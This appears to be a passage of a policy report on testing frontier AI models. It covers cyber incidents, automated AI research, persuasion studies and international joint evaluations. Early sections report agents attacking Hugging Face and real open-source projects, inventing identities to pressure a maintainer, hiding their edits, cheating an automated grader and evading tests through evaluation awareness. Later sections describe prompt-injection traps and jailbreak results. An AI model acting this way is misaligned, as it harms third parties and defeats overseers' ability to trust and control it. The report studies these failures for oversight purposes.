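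Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. Evaluators have to give a model a large budget to measure its full ability, as the cyber tests showed, but here the large budget also gave the agents more time to go beyond their instructions. After the incident, OpenAI wrote a new evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises systems outside its task.

### The British tests

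AISI had a similar incident less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two cyber ranges. It ran seven models on them 122 times in total, with internet access and with the developers' cyber filters turned off. Across ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. One agent also left public offers of collaboration,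 along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used.

The two remaining actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 therefore overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). If the runs had been independent, the 95% interval for Mythos 5 would be about 11% to 35%. The real uncertainty is wider because some agents picked up what others had left behind, so the runs weren't fully independent.

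According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks that agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. But AISI says it did not specifically tell the agents to leave the open internet alone or to avoid manipulating people, because this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. The activity began on July 25, and AISI's general security monitoring caught it on July 28. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour.

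On September 28, AISI published results from simulations that gave models a similar opportunity without the risk of real harm. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people's systems depend on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* had described Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misconduct.

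Both findings could be true, because a hard cyber exercise gives a model more reason to attack something than most ordinary coding jobs do. A count of completed attacks also combines propensity with capability. Suppose two models each start an unrequested attack in 40% of runs. If one model's attacks work one time in four and the other's three times in four, their completion rates are 10% and 30%, even though their propensity is the same. Astra is much better at hacking, so skill may explain part of the gap that AISI found. The completion rate matters most to the victims of an attack, but officials also need to know how often each model started one to separate propensity from skill.

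### Why a clean result is weaker evidence

Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that Larch would break its rules in ordinary use. They have a test that catches a rule-breaking model 80% of the time and wrongly flags a well-behaved one 1% of the time. If Larch passes, their estimate should fall to about 17% under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

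Now suppose that a rule-breaking Larch usually recognises a test, an ability specialists call evaluation awareness, and behaves well until it's over. The test catches such a model only 20% of the time, so a pass lowers the estimate to just 45%, which hardly justifies the cost of running the test. But if Larch misbehaves, the estimate still rises to about 95%, compared with 99% for the better test. Hiding misconduct from testers makes passes more common and failures rarer, so a failure is still strong evidence that the model breaks rules.

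This applies to the reassuring findings above. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment results for Astra. The same caution applies to Souly and colleagues' finding of no confirmed sabotage and to AISI's finding that no model tried to copy itself.

An exception is that a model may mistake the real world for a game and do things there that it wouldn't do knowingly. AISI's July incident may be an example. AISI told its agents to attack simulated networks in a contest, and its analysis so far has found mixed evidence on whether the agent realised that the maintainer was a real person. If the agent thought he was part of the exercise, the incident is weaker evidence of willingness to harm people. It would still be a safety problem, because the code could have reached real users either way.

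At OpenAI, the agents recognized that they were in a test but still misbehaved, trying to give the scorer the evidence they thought it would look for. They did little to disguise their reasoning, which was often explicit about cheating. At least for now, evaluators who can read a model's chain of thought are therefore more likely to catch this conduct than those who see only its actions.

### Bad test design or an early sign

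OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents that drew agents away from their goals. The evidence for the role of impossible tasks is strong. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, which made an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Some of AISI's runs had a similar fault, a misconfigured prompt that led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond its task.

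On this reading, engineers can fix most of the problem by setting solvable tasks, cutting off the internet properly and watching the runs as they happen. AISI says its test design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. OpenAI also tested the models in conditions closer to those its customers get, using the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial coding product, and found that their tendency to compromise outside systems could fall by more than a factor of 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs OpenAI checked.

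The agents' aims were also narrow, and they showed little sign of trying to escape their developers' control. They were trying to pass a test, and their attempts to falsify records targeted an automated grader. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of those still running noted that their logins had stopped working and waited. AISI's agents never tried to break out of their isolated environment or attack the institute's systems.

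But the trouble at OpenAI started well before anyone gave these agents an impossible hacking task. In May, one agent was trying to fill in a spreadsheet from files it couldn't open, and another needed a protein database. The agent that needed the database left the first known note to other agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Offices and laboratories produce broken links and impossible requests every day. If a missing file is enough to start an agent probing for ways around its restrictions, the conditions for this behavior aren't especially rare.

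OpenAI wiped the first message board, blocked the weaknesses it knew of and restarted its tests on July 7, but agents had built another board by the next evening. At AISI, some agents went beyond their task even when they had the instructions needed to solve it as intended. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. The hundredfold reduction comes from preliminary experiments by the company concerned. It doesn't show how much risk remains, because that also depends on how high the baseline was and how many agents are running.

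The engineering explanation accounts well for how the agents got the opportunity, but not for why over 90% of those on the board took part in something they called unethical in their own reasoning. The record of rewarded cheating in training explains that better. OpenAI partly accepts this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, and the company plans changes to training as well as to security.

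Under the definition, this is an early form of loss of control only if people also can't readily stop the agents. Once OpenAI knew what was happening, it stopped the tests and began to remove what the agents had left, including 22 administrator accounts they had created. The strongest evidence that the agents were hard to stop comes from July 19, when agents running a different internal model found materials the earlier ones had left behind and used them to regain administrator control. Stopping the first group had not ended the access it had gained. People also had to notice what the agents were doing before they could stop it, and that took twelve days from the founding of the second board.

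Researchers could test the engineering explanation by giving the research model solvable tasks, clear limits and no message board, and seeing whether it still looked for ways out. Outsiders can't do this while OpenAI withholds access to the model, which is a sensible precaution against another attack but also removes the best available evidence. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. If it finds any in tests that were properly set up, the engineering explanation will be much weaker.

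## Automated AI research and persuasion: two less settled categories

Automated AI research and persuasion leave less obvious evidence than the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, after which Hugging Face could count the servers they had entered. Governments also disagree more about whether either belongs on a list of dangerous capabilities. Of the five official texts compared earlier, only the European and Chinese ones name both. Outsiders can barely measure automated AI research. Researchers have measured persuasion rather well, but officials don't agree on when it is harmful.

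### How faster research could outrun testing

AI research includes writing training code, running experiments and deciding which ideas deserve more computing power. If a model does some of this work, its successor arrives sooner, and a better successor may be able to do more of the research. Specialists call this loop recursive self-improvement.

Testing doesn't necessarily speed up as much as research does. Suppose the results of a study of the imaginary model Larch take six months to appear, about as long as those of the Boston trial did. At the usual pace, the developer will have made six months of progress by then. If research runs twice as fast, it will have made what used to be a year's progress, and any safety margin it left below a capability threshold will last half as long.

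Tests before release may also come too late, because the speed-up starts when the company's own staff begin to use the model. They could use Larch for months to help build its successor before a government institute received it.

Public benchmarks are of limited help here. On CORE-Bench, a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. It also says that such scores can't measure how much AI is speeding up AI development. That depends on how staff use the models, how much computing power they have and which parts of the work were slow to begin with.

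*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so outside tests of the public version may understate what the company's researchers can use. The paper also notes that OpenAI advertised GPT-5.6 Sol's help in training a smaller model, which it said had saved researchers several weeks, but did not mention this in the 81-page system card.

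### Anthropic's index

In September 2026 Anthropic published internal figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its prototype "R&D Automation Index" uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3 the AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

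By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. Even a modest error would matter. If the rating model had wrongly rated one in ten collaborative tasks as "leads", the true share in August would have been about 19%.

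The index also doesn't measure speed, because the same value is compatible with different speed-ups. Suppose each category's share of the work equals the share of time it used to take. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, and research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If people had to spend half the time that 26% used to take on briefing Claude and checking its work, research would go only about 1.15 times as fast. If Claude's part again took no time, and collaboration also let staff do the next 64% of the work one and a half times as fast, research would go about 1.9 times as fast.

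The index could rise even without any speed-up. For example, Larch's developer might run a hundred experiments a month, all led by people. Agents then make small experiments so easy to run that staff order 35 more, led by AI, which turn out to be useless. If the index only counted experiments, it would show AI leading 26% of them (35 out of 135), although the company would be learning no more than before.

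The same post also reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a human. That may be enough if the automated review is good, but it means the company already relies on AI to supervise AI research.

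### Has the pace doubled?

Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, even as Claude's share of the work rose. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on an outside investigation with deep access to the company. The assessment makes Anthropic's finding look less secure.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in for METR, thought Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had probably been crossed.

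The two findings differ less than they seem to. An interval from 1.3 to 3 includes speed-ups well short of a doubling, and Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The word "sustained" also matters, because a few months of fast progress could be luck. Still, METR's central estimate is a doubling, and it would be unwise to cite the company's earlier finding without mentioning this later estimate.

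Mowshowitz also observes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The case for acceleration became much stronger once METR added Anthropic's unreleased models. A government that tracked only released models could therefore have missed that evidence.

Outsiders can do little to check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, which is what a forecaster would most want to read. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

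### Two papers that the experts rejected

Kirgis and colleagues tested the ability more directly. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was whether researchers can adjust a language model's "personality" by editing its internal parameters. The other was how to detect when changes in the data have made a model for tabular data unreliable. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

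The human experts rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. But one had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, often for the same faults the human experts later found, the agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction. Both finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent.

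A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, except that this agent used up its budget in just over two days instead of underspending.

Two papers are a tiny sample. By the Wilson formula used earlier for cyber ranges, two failures out of two are compatible with a true success rate as high as 66%. The reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose. The team released what it could of the reviews and logs so that others can check its interpretation. It had also asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Most of those who answered were too pessimistic about the engineering, and the median forecast was a 30% chance that the agents would produce a paper worth at least a weak acceptance.

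The study is good evidence that these agents couldn't replace a researcher on an open-ended question in the summer of 2026, but much weaker evidence that they can't speed up AI research. A company whose agents do the engineering while people choose the questions could still work much faster. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. Much of that development consists of improving a known score, which agents already do well.

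### What an outside auditor would need to see

An earlier review shows that a company's own summary can establish little. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

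METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the lowest possible answer in the survey of 16 employees was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The results would therefore have looked reassuring even if every employee had put the chance at 40%. Five employees initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them, and one never directly answered the question.

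METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the report didn't establish it. Its reviewers relied on other evidence, including the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field. Evidence from public use doesn't exist for a model that only a company's own staff can use.

So an auditor would need the records behind the index, and people to rate a random sample of them. This needn't be expensive, since a sample of 400 records would be enough to estimate a share of 26% to within about four percentage points, if the raters agreed with each other. The auditor would also need dated test scores for unreleased models. METR recommended tracking research spending and algorithmic efficiency, which is the amount of computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. These figures would help to separate progress due to AI labour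 from progress due to more chips. Records of where projects get stuck would probably be the hardest to obtain, because they would also be valuable to competitors.

Finally, the auditor must be able to report bad news. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's earlier review, although it didn't. In the November assessment, it could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the conclusions depended on the redacted information. Anthropic now plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access as its internal risk teams have. Governments currently have only one company's index, so they can't tell whether 26% is high. If other companies brought in evaluators on the same terms, the figures might become comparable.

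### How persuasive the models are

Persuasion is easier to study from outside, because researchers can recruit people and have a model talk to them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, reports four such experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations.

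In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a person or a model for a median of 14 minutes and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers subtracted any change in that group's ratings from the change in the other participants' ratings.

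The human persuaders included ordinary survey workers, the best performers among the 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Attitude shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
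|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The last two rows use slightly different baselines. When the researchers compared each group with the AI in the same experiment, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points. The debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

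In the fourth experiment, participants could give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The paper describes Claude as more than three times as effective. The difference of about 15 pence is well supported, but the ratio is less certain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence.

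The models seem to be more persuasive because they write more. They wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

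Limiting message length may not be a sufficient safeguard, because the restricted AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world, and anyone with enough computing power could run a million copies of it.

### What the experiments can't show about elections

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

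The questions also measured attitudes rather than votes. Moving someone from 40 to 54 on a policy question may not change their vote, which depends on party loyalty and the candidates too. And the participants were paid to pay attention. If a campaign got 2% of voters to sit through a similar conversation and one in twenty of them changed their vote, it would move one vote in a thousand, which would matter only in a very close race. Hackenburg and colleagues make the related point that, for mass persuasion, the number of people reached can matter more than how well each message is crafted.

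The set-up probably also put the humans at a disadvantage. They couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, as a real texting campaign might, and canvassers may do better face to face. The comparison also left out friends and doctors, whom people already trust. These limits don't undermine the finding about strangers exchanging text messages, a common situation online.

### Manipulation, political security or speech

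Suppose Larch holds text conversations with a million people and argues, with accurate figures, that their government should cancel a dam. States could describe this in at least three ways.

European officials would also want to know how a model persuades people. The EU's code covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, which arguably includes persuading people with invented figures but not with accurate information. European testers therefore have to check for accuracy and deception as well as measure how far opinions moved. These checks are more pressing because Hackenburg and colleagues found that audiences didn't screen out false claims.

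China's security officials care more about who is speaking and the political effect. In an article published on September 13, 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that adversaries' abuse of AI could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security". The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* reports that his top concern was "hostile forces" waging "cognitive warfare" with tools such as fabricated rumours, deepfakes and social media bots. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) adds that Chen wanted a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks to be set up quickly.

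Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, a post on a translation blog, summarises the ministry's worry that someone could mass-produce persuasive, human-seeming discourse cheaply and so threaten the Communist Party's rule. The British experiments measured something close to this. But the ministry is concerned with threats to the Party's position, so even an accurate argument about a dam could count as one if the Party objected to the people who paid for it.

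One could also object that governments shouldn't assess this ability at all, because arguing about policy is speech. An official who scores how well a model argues for lower immigration, and restricts the model if the score is too high, can suppress arguments because they are persuasive. The objection applies whether or not the model is dangerous, because it holds that a government facing an election is poorly placed to decide on such restrictions. It is weaker against a study that only publishes its measurements, as the British institute's did, than against a threshold that triggers restrictions.

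This view would fit American traditions of free speech, but official silence on persuasion does not show that the government holds it. The American order of June 2026 omits persuasion because it covers only cyber capabilities. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, but he was responding to a call to slow AI development in general.

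These differences affect what governments could tell each other. The British institute doesn't share its conversation transcripts, partly because transcripts showing how far each person's opinion moved could be used to train more persuasive models. A Chinese official might see a British request for data on persuading Chinese citizens as preparation for what Chen warned about.

### What would change either category's place on a shared list

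For automated research, the most useful step would be for the same outsiders to apply their method at a second company. If they also found that progress had roughly doubled there, the case for a shared entry would be strong, because every government's tests would be going out of date faster. Officials could act on the overall pace without learning how any company achieved it, so secrecy would be less of an obstacle. A range such as "1.3 to 3 times" tells competitors little they could use, though other governments would have to trust whoever calculated it.

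The case would weaken if the pace fell back, or if stronger models kept failing at open-ended questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Another round of rejections would suggest that a self-sustaining loop is less likely in the near term, though engineering could still get faster. Governments could then treat automated research as a source of other risks, as the European code does.

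Governments are more likely to agree on persuasion if the entry is narrow. Those that disagree about political argument could still agree to assess whether AI systems can pose as real people to commit fraud, or can pressure someone who controls access to an important system. In the British institute's own incident in July, an agent invented identities to push a volunteer into approving malicious code. Testers can study this kind of manipulation without taking a political position, and free-speech objections carry little weight against such tests.

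A broader entry on the power to change public opinion would need evidence from outside paid surveys, especially on votes and repeated contact with chatbots. If regular conversations kept opinions from drifting back, the small lasting effect found in September would understate the danger. If the effect faded just as fast each time, ordinary election rules might be enough.

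## Tests across borders: joint exercises and tests of other countries' models

Even if governments agreed on one list of dangerous capabilities, they would still need test results that are comparable across countries. They can get evidence about each other's models in two ways. They can test together, which requires agreeing on methods and often getting the developer's cooperation. Or one government can download another country's open-weight model and test it without needing permission.

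### The network of institutes

In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members, though India hosted the 2026 summit. Kenya is the only African member, and there are no members from Latin America.

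The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's announcement of the change, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presented testing mainly as a way to build public trust so that people adopt the technology. CAISI, which hosted the meeting, wrote in February 2026 that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, as well as for high-quality measurement.

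Dropping the word "safety" has a practical advantage, though it may look like a retreat, because governments that disagree about which dangers matter can still agree on how to count a model's successes. But such an agreement doesn't commit anyone to act on a high score.

The United States and Britain went further in late 2024, when their institutes jointly tested two models before release. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describe the tests. (CAISI was then called US AISI.) Both tests depended on the companies granting early access.

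### What the joint exercises tested

In the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in October and November 2024, teams from the US, the UK and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used three public benchmarks, which covered school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in fourteen languages. The network acknowledged that the first two were probably too easy to distinguish between strong models. But the teams wanted to learn how to run a test together, so they met weekly and recorded every choice, such as the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

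Singapore, Japan and the UK then led an exercise on testing models in different languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented it in Paris in February 2025 in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The full report, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025), names participants from every network member except the United States.

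The US is also missing from the participants in the next exercise, on AI agents, which was the largest the members had run. The network published it in July 2025. Singapore led one half, which tested whether agents would help with fraud or leak sensitive information, and the UK led the other, which tested hacking skill (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

In Singapore's half, some tasks were openly malicious, such as a request to find a fake passport. Others were harmless jobs with a trap. For example, an agent might have to read a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or post a set of tweets, one of which contained a password. The agent passed if it refused the malicious requests and did the harmless jobs safely. Refusing a harmless job counted as a failure.

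The exercise used 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Singapore ran them all on two models. Two other models graded the results, and people from the participating institutes graded them again. "Model A", a large closed model, passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from about 33% to 57% depending on the language. "Model B", a smaller open-weight model, averaged 23%. The best pass rate in the earlier exercise, where models only had to hold a conversation, was about 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but such a large drop is hard to attribute to the choice of tasks alone.

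The institutes didn't name the models, because they wanted to study methods rather than rank products. Officials can therefore learn a good deal about testing from the report, but they can't use it to judge a particular model that a hospital might buy.

### How one model gets several scores

Canada's team noticed that both models resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English. The models were worse at following instructions in Farsi, including the malicious ones, and their tools failed more often, so the better results didn't come from greater caution. A government that had only the Farsi scores could easily have mistaken these failures for a safeguard. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

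The teams reported different scores even for the same run in a single language. In their parts of the report, the Canadian team gives Model A's pass rate in English as 57.1%, and the French team gives it as 60%. The gap is about five tasks out of 156, and one team may have left out the tasks that nobody could grade.

The grading itself caused far larger differences. People and the two grading models disagreed on between 15% and 41% of tasks, depending on the language and the grader. The grading models classed a request to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one as harmless. When an agent started on a malicious job but paused to ask a question, people usually failed it and some grading models passed it. The grading models were generally more lenient than people but stricter in Mandarin, so a government can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount. People also disagreed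 with one another, for example on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

The hacking half of the exercise tested two open-weight models, E and F. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also describes the AI Office's role. The testers used Intercode, a set of 79 hacking puzzles, and Cybench, a set of 40 harder ones. The US didn't take part, but the testers used CAISI's version of Cybench.

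After agreeing on a common starting point, the testers changed one setting at a time and gave each model ten attempts at each task. The choice of benchmark affected the results more than any setting did. Model E solved about 68% of Intercode tasks and 11% of Cybench tasks.

A higher temperature reduced Model E's success but hardly affected Model F. On Intercode, raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 made Model E try more than twice as many distinct actions, while its average score fell by 39%. Seah and colleagues' list of key findings says Model F was the sensitive one, contradicting their own analysis. The labels were probably swapped by accident, but a reader who relied on that list alone would adjust the temperature for the wrong model.

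Some of the tests were faulty. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40% of Model F's failed runs and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The scores therefore understate what these two models could do, although a better model might have worked around such faults.

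Doubling the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million made almost no difference to either model's results, though the report warns that stronger models may need a higher limit. An institute could reasonably have adopted 2.5 million as a shared standard from this result. That standard would have been out of date within a year, because the UK's later work found models that needed at least 30 million tokens to finish its simulated company network. Any shared setting like this should probably have an expiry date.

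### What the institutes agreed to standardise

The network (NAAIMES) published its first formal guidance when it met in Seoul in July 2026. *Best Practice* (2026) is for outside evaluators who test models for governments and businesses, and much of it reads like a list of things that had gone wrong in the exercises.

Its central rule is that evaluators comparing models should always grade them in the same way but may prompt them differently. If the aim is to measure each model's best performance, a shared prompt that works well for one model and badly for another makes the comparison less fair. Evaluators should check any grading model against human judgements on a sample. They should keep full logs and record the exact model version, the code, the settings, whether safeguards were on, and which company's servers ran the model. The choice of host matters because the same open-weight model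 can have materially different abilities on two companies' servers, for example if one company stores the parameters less precisely to save money.

Evaluators should also not report a score on the same tasks they used to improve the set-up. NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of a benchmark for tuning and keeping the rest for the final score. This is good practice, but a small benchmark may then have too few tasks left for a precise score. If the imaginary model Larch solves 30% of a hundred exercises, the 95% interval is about 18 points wide. If the testers keep only 25 exercises for the final score and Larch again solves about 30%, the interval widens to about 34 points. Cybench would have only 8 to 12 tasks left for the final score. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and institutes will often have to depart from it when testing for dangerous capabilities, where good tasks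 are scarce.

The guidance covers only automated tests in which a model answers questions. It leaves out tests of agents, safeguards and propensity, studies of human uplift, expert assessments, and how to interpret results. It therefore excludes the UK's simulated networks, the Boston laboratory trial and any test for unprompted misconduct, which have provided most of the useful evidence about severe harm. Starting with the easiest kind of test makes sense when ten members have to agree on every line, but the agreement doesn't yet cover the tests that governments most need to compare.

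UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network will turn to agents next. In February, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed some basic remaining disagreements, including how flexible report templates should be and whether every test should start from a theory of how harm would occur.

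The full network doesn't appear to have published another joint exercise since July 2025. But in June 2026 two members, the Singaporean and Korean institutes, published a joint evaluation of whether agents leak data during ordinary work, with no attacker involved (SG AISI and KR AISI, 2026). They chose the subject because the previous exercise had shown that agents had difficulty handling sensitive data even without an attacker, and that human and automated graders were inconsistent. Small follow-ups like this may be more productive than large exercises, because two teams can agree on what counts as a leak faster than nine can.

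### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

To test a published model, a government needs only the model's parameters and enough computing power. CAISI has tested named Chinese models this way more than any other institute has.

CAISI's first large report, dated September 30, 2025, was about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention that January. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

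DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, and that downloads of its models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

The jailbreak result matters most to people who use DeepSeek's models unmodified. If a company builds a customer-service tool on one, a well-known trick will usually get past the model's refusals. The gap between DeepSeek's models and the American ones is much smaller for a determined attacker, since the British institute had jailbroken every system it tested. The 8% for the American models covers only one common technique, and a serious attacker would try others.

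Two months later, CAISI called Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the leading American ones. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. These are six of them:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
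| Software repairs, public (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering, private (PortBench) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Science problems (FrontierScience) | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |

V4 Pro was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 34 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. A simpler explanation than DeepSeek training its model on the public problems is that the public test has become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored almost the same as V4 Pro on both tests, so the wider gap is not unique to DeepSeek's model. Training on the public problems may also have raised DeepSeek's or OpenAI's scores on that test.

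### Whether a rival can be a fair judge

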